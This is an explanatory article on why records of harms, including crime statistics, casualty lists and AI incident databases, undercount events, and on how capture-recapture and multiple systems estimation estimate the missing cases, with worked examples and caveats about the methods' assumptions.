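# Correcting AI training and evaluation data that undercount harms

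## What harm records leave out, and why the gaps have a pattern

A harm record is a dataset of harmful events, such as the deaths in a war, the crimes in a city, the abusive posts on a platform or the accidents involving an AI system. Almost all harm records are incomplete. Some events have no witness, some witnesses tell nobody, and some reports never get added to the dataset. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events are missing with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. It compares two or more incomplete records of the same events and uses the overlap between them to estimate the total. The method matters for AI because developers train their systems partly on harm records and use them to judge how safe those systems are.

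Three kinds of record come up most often. An incident report describes one event that somebody chose to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, though they note that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. A moderation log holds posts, images or chatbot conversations that a user or an automatic filter flagged, usually with the moderator's decision. A casualty record names or counts people killed or injured, and its compilers use press reports, morgues, army files and families' testimony.

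Developers use harm records as training labels. A filter for threats learns from examples that people have marked as threats, so it learns little about kinds of threat that nobody marks. Developers also build safety tests from known cases, running a new model before release on prompts or situations that have led to harm. After release, they watch incoming reports to see whether the model does more harm than its predecessor. In each of these uses, an event missing from the record looks the same as one that never happened.

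### How an event reaches the record

When screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the harm is recorded only if several things happen. First, somebody has to notice that something went wrong, but most rejected applicants see only a polite email. Somebody then has to attribute the rejection to the software, which is hard because, as Santoro (2026) notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, employers have no duty to disclose when or how AI takes part in screening. Next, the applicant or someone else has to report the case. Finally, whoever keeps the record has to judge the report credible, decide that it fits the record's definition and enter it correctly.

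Suppose 1,000 such rejections happen. If people notice 60% of them, 600 are left. If they trace half of those to the software, 300 are left, and if they report 40% of those, 120. The keepers of the record accept 80% of the reports, and the record ends up with 96 entries. These percentages are invented, but none of them is outlandish, and together they lose 904 events out of 1,000. Each percentage applies only to events that survived the stage before, so the chance of getting all the way through is the product:

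0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096

A *list* is one source's record of events, treated as an incomplete sample of all events of that kind. The *catch probability* is the chance that a given event is on a given list, here 9.6%. The *hidden count* is the number of events on no list. With a single list, the hidden count in the example is 904. A second list, such as one of court filings, might include a few dozen of those 904 and reduce the hidden count by that many.

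People drop out at each stage for different reasons, and some of those reasons depend on how the reporting system is designed. Wei and Heim describe a voluntary system in which companies report directly to a regulator. If the regulator can also fine companies, they may stay quiet to avoid a fine, and people then learn little from a system meant to help them learn from accidents.

Some reporting systems do catch most incidents, though. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that had already come in from elsewhere. Aviation has had decades to build these channels. Knowledge about AI incidents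 is probably scattered among developers, business customers, users and bystanders, and the public databases of AI incidents depend largely on news stories and volunteer submissions.

### Unknown harms and unknown uses

If applicants in the example reported 80% of the cases they traced to the software instead of 40%, the record would double from 96 entries to 192, even if the number of wrongful rejections stayed the same. Santoro gives four possible explanations for a doubled count of AI harms: the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as much AI may be in use. The count alone is not enough to distinguish them.

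A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred. Unrecorded harms make the numerator too small, and for most uses of AI nobody knows the denominator. Santoro treats self-driving cars as the one exception, since regulators can divide crashes by miles driven and compare companies, places and years. For deepfakes, there is no registry of generated media and no agreement on whether to count files made, people exposed, or settings in which a fake could do damage. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, but that is a count of companies. The denominator would have to be the number of individual decisions that AI shaped, which vendors do not report.

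Health care has the opposite problem, with several denominators to choose from. One could count every model output, including the many that no clinician looks at; every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation; or every patient encounter in which an AI system was running. If ten patients were harmed in 10,000 hospital stays, and each stay produced 100 model outputs, the rate would be one per 1,000 stays but one per 100,000 outputs. Most electronic health records do not yet flag AI-assisted decisions as a separate category, so hospitals often could not calculate the rate per decision even if they preferred it.

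Santoro calls the denominator, or how often people used the system, the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. That may be right for tracking a single system over time. But when comparing hospitals or products, dividing an incomplete count of harms by an accurate count of uses can itself do harm, because the hospital whose staff report most diligently will have the worst recorded rate. Capture-recapture and related methods can estimate how many harms went unrecorded, but not how often people used the system.

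### Even and patterned undercounts

An undercount is even when every kind of event has the same chance of being recorded. If 1,000 wrongful rejections and 2,000 privacy leaks happen in a year, and a record catches 9.6% of each, it will hold 96 rejections and 192 leaks. Both totals are far too low, but the record still correctly shows twice as many leaks as rejections. If the chance of being recorded stays the same from year to year, the trends are right too. Anyone who knows that chance can correct every total by dividing by it.

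In a patterned undercount, the catch probability differs between kinds of event, which makes comparisons between them misleading. Suppose a second harm also has 1,000 events, but they pass the first three stages at 1.5 times the rates for rejections (90%, 75% and 60%), with the same 80% of reports accepted. The record then holds 324 of these events and 96 rejections. The second harm looks more than three times as common as rejections, although the two are equally common, because the differences at each stage multiply. Collecting ten times as many entries in the same way would not correct this, since the larger record would have the same skew.

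Dividing the events into strata can help. A *stratum* is a subgroup, defined for example by place, language or type of harm, that analysts estimate separately before adding up the results. This works best if the events within each stratum have roughly the same chance of being recorded, which is hard to verify.

Criminologists have argued over unrecorded crime for two centuries, and they call it the *dark figure*. *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime* (Haverkamp, 2020) defines it as all offences committed that never came to the attention of police or courts. A writer named Oba coined the German word *Dunkelziffer* in 1908. *Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime* (De Castelbajac, 2014) traces how the metaphor later caught on in England in the years before the country's first national victim survey.

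Kivivuori's *Discovery of Hidden Crime* (2011) describes how the "moral statisticians" of the nineteenth century tabulated divorce, suicide and crime, and worried about what their tables left out. They were reassured mainly by a doctrine that unrecorded crimes stood in a constant ratio to recorded ones. Haverkamp traces this doctrine to Adolphe Quetelet, the founder of modern social statistics, who thought the ratio differed little from one offence to another. In other words, they assumed an even undercount. Had they been right, court statistics would have been good enough for comparing offences. The doctrine survived until the middle of the twentieth century, when British and American researchers began to study hidden crime directly and found that it did not hold.

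### Crimes the police hear about

Victim surveys are now the standard way to find crimes missing from police records. Interviewers ask a random sample of people what crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out. The answers help estimate the probability that police records include each type of crime, but they cover only the stages up to the police finding out, since police may decline to record what they hear. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which reaches about 240,000 people in a typical year.

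The share of crimes reported to the police in 2024 varied widely by type of crime. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, report that the police learned of 75% of motor vehicle thefts but only 25% of other household thefts, and 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims' reasons for not reporting included fearing reprisal, not wanting to get the offender into trouble, believing the police could or would do nothing, and considering the matter personal or too trivial.

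The survey estimates that there were 841,000 motor vehicle thefts and 561,000 rapes and sexual assaults in 2024, a ratio of three to two. Multiplying each by the share that reached the police gives about 631,000 and 132,000, a ratio of nearly five to one. Someone who had only the police's information would greatly overestimate how common motor vehicle theft is relative to rape and sexual assault.

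Some of these percentages are uncertain. The Bureau was testing a new questionnaire in 2024 and gave the old one to only about half the sample, roughly 109,000 people. In 2023 the share was 46% for rape and sexual assault and 42% for robbery, which would put the two about level. Tapp and Coen mark both changes as statistically significant, but changes that large in one year, measured with half the sample, should be treated with caution. The difference between vehicle theft and other theft is much more reliable, at 72% against 25% in 2023 and almost the same in 2024. The distortion in the worked example also appears with the 2023 figures, which give a true ratio of 1.7 to one and a ratio of 2.6 to one among the incidents the police heard about.

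Pooling several years of data makes the numbers steadier and shows that reporting also varies by place. Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, found that the police learned of 13.5% of rapes and sexual assaults against people living in urban areas, 29.1% in suburban areas and 52.4% in rural areas. The margins of error are wide, but the urban and rural ranges do not come close to overlapping. If a city and a rural district had the same true rate of these crimes, the rate known to police would be almost four times as high in the rural district.

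A single correction for place would not fix this, because the urban share was higher than the suburban share for robbery (63% against 49%) but lower for sexual assault. The catch probability depends on the type of crime and the place together, so an analyst would need a separate stratum for each combination, and the small strata would have the fewest survey respondents.

Victim surveys also miss some crimes. They leave out murder because the victim can't be interviewed, and Haverkamp notes that samples often exclude homeless people, prisoners and nursing home residents, some of whom face a higher risk than average. Haverkamp also distinguishes the relative dark figure, which is unrecorded crime that surveys can reveal, from the absolute or double dark figure, which surveys miss too because the people involved don't regard what happened as a crime, have forgotten it, or won't tell an interviewer.

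The number of crimes a survey finds depends on how it asks about them. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that the half of the 2024 sample given the new questionnaire yielded an estimate of 911,000 rapes and sexual assaults, compared with 561,000 from the old one, while the robbery figures barely differed. The Bureau warns that the two versions are not comparable, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the difference was generally greater for crimes that more often go unreported. The old survey, which was used to measure what police records miss, therefore seems to have undercounted similar crimes itself.

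### War deaths and the size of the event

Casualty records have no comparable routine survey behind them, so researchers often have to check one incomplete list against another. Iraq Body Count has collected press and other public reports of civilian deaths since the 2003 invasion. Its researchers had an unusual chance to check their database in October 2010, when WikiLeaks released the US military's own incident logs for 2004 to 2009. For *Iraq War Logs* (2010), they took a sample of the logs and checked whether each death was already in the database.

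The project's list already included over 95% of the deaths in logs that recorded ten or more civilians killed, compared with about 73% in logs that recorded one or two. Most of the deaths new to the project came from targeted assassinations, drive-by shootings and checkpoint killings, which took one to three lives at a time and seldom made the news. This is event-size bias, in which larger events are more likely to be listed.

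Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, made the same sort of comparison and found that coverage rose much more steeply with the number of deaths per event. They drew 2,500 fatal incidents from the logs and rated how likely each was to appear in the press-based database. They found a likely match for 94.1% of events with 20 or more deaths and 17.4% of single killings. They estimated that the database already held 46% of the deaths in the logs, while Iraq Body Count's own estimate for the civilian category was 81%.

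The two teams agree about large events but disagree enormously about small ones. Ball and Price examined the dispute in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to records of mass violence. They attribute it mostly to record linkage, the process of deciding which entries on different lists describe the same event. One entry in the press-based database records 35 bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military logs for that day also record 35 bodies in Baghdad, spread over 27 reports. These may be the same 35 people, different people or a mixture, and the entry has too little detail to settle it. Iraq Body Count treated them as the same. Carpenter and colleagues had only a summary version of the logs, which made some true matches hard to find.

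Ball and Price conclude that Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some matches and that Iraq Body Count probably made too many. Iraq Body Count disputes this, as does Michael Spagat, an academic who works closely with the project. They all agree on the direction of the bias, but its size could lie anywhere between two figures that are far apart.

Ball and Price also have a way of looking at event size that needs no second list. They counted how many separate sources the database had for each event. Events with one victim had 2.8 sources on average, events with 6 to 14 victims had 7.6, and events with 15 or more had 12.5. More than a quarter of the single killings rested on one source alone. If so many small events only just made it onto the list, it is reasonable to suppose that many others had no source at all and stayed off it. (An earlier version of their analysis had found a much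 weaker pattern, because they had overlooked that the project publishes only some of its sources. Spagat pointed out the mistake, and the corrected data strengthened their case.)

They do not estimate the number of missing events from source counts, because the standard formulas assume that sources find events independently, and journalists follow each other's stories. They do say that a raw count by weapon, perpetrator or type of victim will mislead, because small killings differ from large ones in all these respects. A tally of causes of death from such a list will overstate bombing relative to shooting.

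The military logs were also incomplete. Some entries had zeros in the columns for deaths even though the written summary described people dying. For the two American assaults on Fallujah in 2004, the press-based database lists at least 1,226 civilian deaths, while the logs list almost 800 "enemy" dead and at most a handful of civilians. Over the whole period, Iraq Body Count estimated that about 64,000 deaths were in both sources, 15,000 only in the logs and 27,000 only in its own database, for a total of about 106,000 known deaths. The deaths missing from both sources are the hidden count, which can only be estimated.

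## Estimating missed events from two lists

Suppose that in one year a city's police record 200 serious assaults, its hospitals record 150, and 60 assaults are on both lists. The hospitals recorded 60 of the 200 assaults that the police know about, or 30%. If they also record 30% of all assaults, their 150 entries are 30% of the total, and the total is 150 / 0.3 = 500. Together the lists hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different assaults, so 210 are on neither list.

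The argument also works from the other side. The police caught 60 of the hospitals' 150 assaults, or 40%, and 200 / 0.4 is again 500. If n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of events on both and N is the unknown total, the reasoning is that m / n1 should be about equal to n2 / N. Rearranged, this is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reviews attempts to count victims of modern slavery. It explains the intuition that a large overlap suggests the lists include most of the population, while a small one suggests they miss a lot. For example, the estimate would be 300 assaults if the police and hospital lists shared 100, but 1,500 if they shared 20.

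The same data fit in a table with one empty cell:

| | On the hospital list | Not on the hospital list |
|---|---|---|
| On the police list | 60 | 140 |
| Not on the police list | 90 | unknown |

Among assaults on the hospital list, 60 are on the police list for every 90 that are not. If the ratio is the same among assaults that never reached a hospital, the 140 police-recorded assaults in the top row imply 140 × 90 / 60 = 210 in the empty cell. This estimate extrapolates from recorded events to unrecorded ones. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in the Gaza conflict, calls this extrapolation the fundamental problem of capture-recapture.

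### From French births to Norwegian trout

John Graunt used a similar method to estimate the population of London in 1662, long before the method got its name. Kuusela (2012) writes in *Laplace* that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed doing the same for all of France in 1783 and carried out the survey in 1802. French parishes registered births, which gave Laplace one list covering the whole country. For the other, he had people counted in communities across 30 departments, choosing the communities partly for their "zealous and intelligent mayors".

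Those communities had 2,037,615 inhabitants and about 71,866 births a year, or one birth for every 28.35 people. France had roughly a million births a year, which gave an estimated population of 28.35 million. Manly, McDonald and Amstrup (2005) point out in *Introduction to the handbook* that this is the Lincoln-Petersen calculation. France's newborns are the first list, the people counted in the communities are the second, and the newborns in those communities are the overlap.

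Laplace also calculated how far off his estimate might be, which was new. He put the odds at about 300,000 to 1 against an error of more than half a million people. A census ordered in 1801 had counted a million fewer people than he estimated, but it was considered unreliable, so we can't use it to check whether he was right.

About 25 years later, Adolphe Quetelet, the statistician associated with the doctrine that the ratio of recorded to unrecorded crime is constant, planned a similar estimate for the Low Countries. Baron de Keverberg objected in 1827 that the population was too varied for any sample to represent it. Quetelet accepted the objection and lost interest in the method.

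Fisheries research later revived the method. *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025) dates its use in that field to the Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen's work on fish in enclosed waters in the 1890s. Frederick Lincoln applied it to ducks in 1930, using bands returned by hunters, and another researcher applied it to tsetse flies in 1933. Petersen's credit for the method is disputed, and *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?* (Goudie and Goudie, 2007) examines the claim that he never used the formula.

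Schwarz's book describes how Knut Dahl estimated the number of brown trout in a small Norwegian lake. Dahl caught 109 trout, clipped a fin on each and put them back. Of the 177 trout in a later catch, 57 had a clipped fin, so the estimate was 109 × 177 / 57 = 338. Dahl had released the marked fish all around the lake so that they would mix with the others. Nobody can do the equivalent with assaults or war deaths. Binette and Steorts note that many of the ecologists' models depend on some experimental control of this kind, and that they know of no such control in the data on slavery.

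### Chance and small overlaps

Even if both lists meet the method's assumptions, the number of matches varies by chance. The estimate divides by that number, so having too few matches raises it more than having too many lowers it. Suppose the police and hospital lists were a tenth as long, with 20 and 15 entries. Six matches would give an estimate of 50. Three more would lower it to 33, but three fewer would raise it to 100, and no matches at all would make it infinite. The estimate is therefore too high on average over many repetitions.

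Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the short lists with six matches, this gives 47 instead of 50, and with three matches it gives 83 instead of 100. For the original lists of 200 and 150 it gives 497, so the correction makes little difference there.

Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2023), in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation*, compared the formulas on 20,000 simulated pairs of lists for each of several set-ups. When the true total was 100 and the lists caught 50% and 20% of events, the Lincoln-Petersen estimates averaged 105.3 and Chapman's averaged 100.1. When both lists caught only 15%, for an expected overlap of about two events, the averages were 146 and 92. The researchers replaced the results from runs with no matches, which would otherwise have made the Lincoln-Petersen average infinite. Chapman's formula is clearly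 better, but it can't make an estimate based on two or three matches reliable. Schwarz relays a recommendation to have more than seven matches.

More matches also make the estimate more precise. Schwarz's rule of thumb for planning is that a 95% range of plus or minus 50% requires 16 matches, plus or minus 25% requires 64, and plus or minus 10% requires 400. For the assault example, his formulas give a standard error of 42 and a 95% range of 424 to 589. As he warns, such a range covers only chance variation, not errors from wrong assumptions, which can easily be larger.

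### What the estimate assumes

Zult and colleagues list four standard assumptions, and a fifth is easy to overlook:

- The population is closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of events.
- The analyst has linked the records correctly, so m is the true number of shared events.
- The lists are independent. Being on one does not change an event's chance of being on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every event has the same catch probability.
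- Every entry is a real event of the right kind and appears only once on its list.

Closure can fail even for past assaults, which can't die or leave as animals can, because lists often cover different periods. Suppose the 500 assaults fall evenly through the year, the police list runs from January to August, and the hospital list runs from May to December. At the same catch probabilities as before, the police record 133 assaults and the hospitals 100, with 20 on both lists, all from May to August. The estimate is 133 × 100 / 20 = 665, which is a third too high. The analyst can fix this by using only the four months both lists cover, which gives the correct estimate of about 167 assaults for those months.

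The estimate stays correct if only one of the lists covers a shorter period. If the police list covers the whole year and the hospital list covers only July to December, the hospital list has 75 entries, 30 of them shared, and 200 × 75 / 30 is still 500. Schwarz describes an equivalent case in which fish die between the two catches. The estimate is still correct for the date of the first catch, provided that marked and unmarked fish die at the same rate.

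### Matching errors, false entries and duplicates

Record linkage can miss a true match or declare a false one. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, points out that neither mistake changes the length of the lists, so both affect the estimate only through m.

If the analyst misses 12 of the 60 true matches, perhaps because a clerk misspelled the victims' names, m falls to 48 and the estimate rises to 625. If the analyst finds all 60 but adds 15 false matches, perhaps by treating two assaults on the same street and evening as one, m rises to 75 and the estimate falls to 400. Both estimates are outside the 95% range of 424 to 589. The disagreement over matching in the Iraqi casualty records matters so much because strict rules raise the estimate of unrecorded deaths and loose rules lower it, even when applied to the same entries. Two logs of an AI agent's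 actions can have the same problem if they share no identifier.

Local knowledge can help match entries across lists. For *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings* (2024), AbuKoura, Checchi and colleagues asked cemetery caretakers, community leaders, women's associations and others to list the deaths they knew of. The researchers compared names, ages, addresses and dates of death one by one. When entries were ambiguous, they asked the volunteers who had collected the data, many of whom knew the families. This is feasible for a couple of hundred deaths but would be hard for a hundred thousand.

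With larger lists, analysts can recheck a sample of the links and adjust m. Suppose the analyst who found only 48 matches takes 50 of the 200 police entries at random, carefully searches the hospital list again, and finds three missed matches and no false ones. Fifty is a quarter of the list, so the best guess is that the whole list has 12 missed matches, which brings m back to 60 and the estimate back to 500. Račinskij tried this on simulated populations of 1,000, rechecking a tenth or a fifth of one list. Rechecking removed nearly all the bias, but the standard error was roughly two to five times what perfect linkage would have given.

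A salmon count in Schwarz's book shows that a few missed matches can change an estimate substantially. Survey teams had tagged 1,510 fish. After spawning, they examined 45,595 carcasses on the river banks and found 279 tags, which gave an estimate of about 247,000 fish. A second team then rechecked 8,462 of the carcasses recorded as untagged and found six with tags. At that rate, the first teams had missed about 32 tags, and correcting for them lowered the estimate by more than 25,000, to about 221,000.

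Some newer methods avoid rechecking links by hand. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) estimates how accurate the links are from the number of links each record has. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) estimates the total without sorting pairs of records into matches and non-matches. Both replace a clerk's judgement with a statistical model that makes assumptions about how matching and non-matching records differ.

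False entries that appear on only one list inflate the estimate. If 30 hoaxes or misclassified accidents get onto the hospital list, it grows from 150 to 180 while the overlap stays at 60, and the estimated number of assaults rises from 500 to 200 × 180 / 60 = 600. If instead ten false rumours reach both the police and the hospitals, both lists and the overlap grow by ten, and the estimate falls to 210 × 160 / 70 = 480.

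Duplicate hospital entries have the same effect as hoaxes if each police entry can match only one hospital entry, because the extra copies look like assaults that the police missed. Thirty duplicates again give an estimate of 600. If the analyst counts every copy as a match, the estimated total may be right by accident. For example, if 12 of the 30 copies describe assaults on both lists, the estimate is 200 × 180 / 72 = 500. But the lists then seem to hold 308 different assaults instead of 290, so the estimated number missing from both lists is 18 too low. It is better to remove duplicates from each list before comparing the two.

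### When one list affects the other

Hospital staff sometimes call the police about a patient with a stab wound. This makes an assault on the hospital list more likely to be on the police list too, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Binette and Steorts mention referrals between organisations as a likely cause of this *list dependence* in data on slavery. Dependence can also make the overlap smaller. A victim who is afraid of the police may go only to a hospital, or a charity that takes on a case may keep it away from other agencies. Ecologists call animals that show these two patterns "trap-happy" and "trap-shy".

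Dependence has a convenient measure in the odds ratio. The odds of being on the police list are 60 to 90 for assaults that are on the hospital list. For assaults that are not, they are 140 to the hidden count. The odds ratio is the first of these divided by the second, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes that it is 1. If it is something else, the true hidden count is 210 multiplied by the odds ratio:

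| Odds ratio | Hidden assaults | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 395 |
| 1 | 210 | 500 |
| 2 | 420 | 710 |

The estimate of 500 is too low when events on one list are more likely to be on the other, and too high when they are less likely to be. An odds ratio of 2, which is not extreme, would mean that the police list includes 40% of the assaults known to hospitals and 25% of the rest.

The bias depends on the share of events that are hidden. Binette and Steorts prove a formula for the bias in large samples, which for two lists simplifies to the hidden share of all events multiplied by (1 / odds ratio − 1). With an odds ratio of 2 and 59% of assaults hidden, as in the last row of the table, the estimate is 30% too low. If only 10% were hidden, the same odds ratio would make it 5% too low. The method is therefore most robust when the lists are nearly complete and people need it least.

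Analysts can't estimate the odds ratio from the two lists alone. The lists give three counts (60, 140 and 90), and estimating the total and the two catch probabilities uses all three, so no data is left to check the odds ratio. Every row of the table therefore fits the counts perfectly. Analysts have to judge the odds ratio from outside knowledge, such as whether the hospitals have a policy of calling the police, or find more lists, since models for three or more lists can allow for some kinds of dependence.

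### Why hard-to-catch events distort the total

Lists can be dependent even if the organisations behind them never communicate. Suppose a city has 1,000 assaults. Half happen in the street in front of witnesses, and the police and the hospitals each record such an assault with probability 0.6. The other half happen at home, where the probability is 0.1 for each list. Within each group, the two lists are independent.

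| | True number | Police list | Hospital list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 500 | 300 | 300 | 180 | 500 |
| Home | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 500 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 350 | 350 | 185 | 662 |

An analyst who pools the two groups gets 350 × 350 / 185, or about 662 assaults, and misses about a third of the true total. The hidden count is even further off, at 147 instead of 485. The formulas that gave a 95% range for the first example give 619 to 709 here, a range that excludes the true total of 1,000.

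The police list is a poor sample of all assaults. Of its 350 entries, 300 are street assaults, which hospitals also record easily. The hospitals therefore record 53% of the assaults on the police list but only 35% of all assaults. The odds ratio between the lists is 3.3 in the pooled data, although it is exactly 1 within each group. *Heterogeneity*, meaning differences between events in the probability of being recorded, thus creates dependence between the lists.

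De Keverberg's objection to Quetelet was a version of this problem. For two lists, Binette and Steorts prove that if each event has its own catch probability, the same for both lists, then in large samples the estimate is never too high, and it is too low whenever the probabilities differ between events. In one of their examples, the probabilities average one in nine, with most lower than that. The two lists together find 20% of the cases, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true number. People sometimes cite this result to defend a two-list estimate as a safe minimum. That is reasonable if this kind of variation is the only problem, but the estimate also rises if matches are missed, if the lists contain false entries, or if events on one list are less likely to be on the other.

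Heterogeneity can also push the estimate up if each list tends to catch the events the other misses. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a toy case with two equally populous regions, where one list mostly captures people in region A and the other mostly people in region B. If each region has 500 events, and each list catches an event with probability 0.6 in its stronger region and 0.1 in the other, each list has 350 entries but they share only 60. The pooled estimate is then 2,042, about twice the true total of 1,000.

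In both cases the solution is to estimate each stratum separately and add the results. In the table, this gives the correct totals of 500 street assaults and 500 home assaults, and in the regional example it gives 300 × 50 / 30 = 500 in each region. The lists then need to be independent only among events of the same kind, which is a weaker assumption than overall independence. Schwarz also recommends first comparing the share of entries that have a match in each stratum. Here 60% of the street assaults on the police list have matches, compared with 10% of the home assaults, a clear sign that hospitals do not record the two kinds equally often.

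But stratified estimates can rest on very few matches. The estimate for home assaults rests on five. One more match would lower it from 500 to 417, and one fewer would raise it to 625. Its 95% range is about 227 to 1,100. The strata that most need a separate estimate tend to have the fewest matches. The analyst also has to know which stratum each entry belongs to. If neither list records where an assault took place, the analyst has only the pooled estimate of 662.

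The estimate can also be correct when one list is lopsided, because the fourth assumption requires equal catch probabilities on only one list. Suppose the police list is as lopsided as before, but the hospital list catches 30% of street assaults and 30% of home assaults. The hospital list then has 300 entries and shares 90 + 15 = 105 with the police list, so the estimate is 350 × 300 / 105 = 1,000, the true total. A random sample of all events would give each event the same chance of being caught by design. Failing that, Schwarz advises catching the second sample by a different method, so that animals that were easy to catch the first time are not automatically easy to catch again.

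None of this helps with events that have no chance of being on either list. If the police and hospitals never learned of any home assaults, the lists would have 300 entries each and share 180, and the estimate would be 500. That is correct for street assaults, but nothing in the data would show that another 500 assaults had happened at home.

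## Three or more lists, and the assumption the data cannot test

With two lists, analysts have no data left to check whether the lists are independent. A third list raises the number of counts from three to seven, so analysts can allow for dependence between some lists and still get an estimate. *Multiple systems estimation* (MSE) is capture-recapture applied to existing records, usually with three or more lists. It assumes less than the two-list method but still relies on one assumption that no amount of data can test.

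### Seven counts and an empty cell

Suppose that in a second city a victims' charity keeps a list of serious assaults, as the police and the hospitals do. An assault can be on any combination of the three lists, which makes eight combinations:

| | Charity and hospital | Charity only | Hospital only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the police list | 10 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Not on the police list | 15 | 40 | 60 | unknown |

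The police list has 150 entries, the hospital list 115 and the charity's list 85, and together they hold 265 different assaults. Adding more lists would still not provide a count of the assaults that appear on none of them. With four lists, there are 16 possible combinations of being on or off each list, of which 15 can be counted, and with seven lists, 127 of the 128 combinations can be counted.

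We can estimate the missing number by starting with the 85 assaults on the charity's list. Of these, 10 are also on both the police and hospital lists, 20 are on the police list but not the hospital list, 15 are on the hospital list but not the police list, and 40 are on neither. The odds ratio between the police and hospital lists is therefore 10 × 40 / (20 × 15) = 1.33, so the two overlap a little more than they would by chance. Among assaults not on the charity's list, the odds ratio is 30 × n000 / (90 × 60), where n000 is the number of assaults on none of the three lists. If the two odds ratios are equal, n000 is 240 and the city had 505 assaults.

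In general notation, n110 is the number of events on the first and second lists but not the third, and so on. The same reasoning then gives:

n000 = n100 × n010 × n001 × n111 / (n110 × n101 × n011)

= 90 × 60 × 40 × 10 / (30 × 20 × 15) = 240

Starting from a different pair of lists leads to the same formula. Zult and colleagues give the version for any number of lists, which divides the product of the counts for events on an odd number of lists by the product of the counts for events on an even number. With two lists, this is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

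With the charity's list added, the police and hospital lists no longer have to be independent, but they must depend on each other equally strongly whether or not the charity knows of the assault. The estimate is less precise because it now includes chance variation from seven counts, with the smallest counts adding the most. The standard error here is about 133.

Small counts also push the estimate up on average, as they do with two lists. Zult and colleagues extend Chapman's correction by adding one to each count in the denominator, which lowers the estimated hidden count from 240 to 207. They tested this on simulated populations of 100 events, with three independent lists that caught 50%, 40% and 30% of them. The uncorrected estimates averaged 112.7, even with the most extreme results capped, and the corrected ones averaged 100.1.

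### Log-linear models

The formula is one case of a log-linear model, the standard tool for this kind of table. Such a model builds the logarithm of each expected count out of separate terms. For three lists, with i, j and k equal to 1 if the event is on the first, second or third list and 0 if it is not, the full model is:

log m(i,j,k) = u + u1·i + u2·j + u3·k + u12·ij + u13·ik + u23·jk + u123·ijk

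For events on no list, every term except u disappears, so the hidden count is e^u. The terms u1, u2 and u3 reflect how much each list catches. The two-way terms describe dependence between pairs of lists. For example, e^u12 is the odds ratio between the police and hospital lists among assaults that the charity does not know about. Among assaults the charity does know about, that odds ratio is multiplied by e^u123, where u123 is the three-way interaction.

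The model has eight unknown terms and only seven counts to estimate them from. Analysts usually set the last term to zero, which is the *no-highest-order-interaction assumption*. A model that keeps all the other terms is *saturated*, meaning that it reproduces the seven counts exactly. Analysts can also drop some of the two-way terms, and the answer then depends on which ones they keep:

| Pairs allowed to depend on each other | Hidden assaults | Total |
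|---|---|---|
| None | 163 | 428 |
| Police and hospital | 160 | 425 |
| Police and charity, hospital and charity | 180 | 445 |
| All three | 240 | 505 |

The way the lists were made sometimes suggests which terms to drop. In *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System*, Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2019) discuss counts made one after another, such as a census and its follow-up surveys. It is often reasonable to assume that each count affects the next but that the first has no direct effect on the third. Chatterjee and Bhuyan also complain that practitioners find the terms hard to interpret. Their own model assumes that one list copies another for some share of the population, and it estimates those shares. This is easier to picture, but it covers only dependence that makes lists overlap more.

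Neither kind of model separates the causes of dependence. Chatterjee and Bhuyan point out that the same pattern of overlaps can arise because hospitals telephone the police or because some assaults are more visible than others. An analyst who sees a large two-way term therefore can't tell which of the two produced it.

Lists that record people as they leave the population, such as registers of deaths or emigration, also shorten the time in which other lists can record them. Somebody who dies in March can't turn up at a clinic in June, so the lists share fewer people than they otherwise would, and the usual estimate comes out too high. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) instead models the order in which people join the lists.

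### Different totals from the same counts

If the odds ratio between the police and hospital lists is twice as high among assaults the charity doesn't know about as among those it does, the hidden count is 480 instead of 240, and the total is 745. If it is half as high, the hidden count is 120 and the total is 385. All three assumptions fit the seven counts perfectly.

Differences of this size could easily arise. If charity workers accompany some of their clients to both the police and a hospital, they raise the odds ratio among clients but not among other people, and 505 is too high. We cannot tell from the counts whether they do this.

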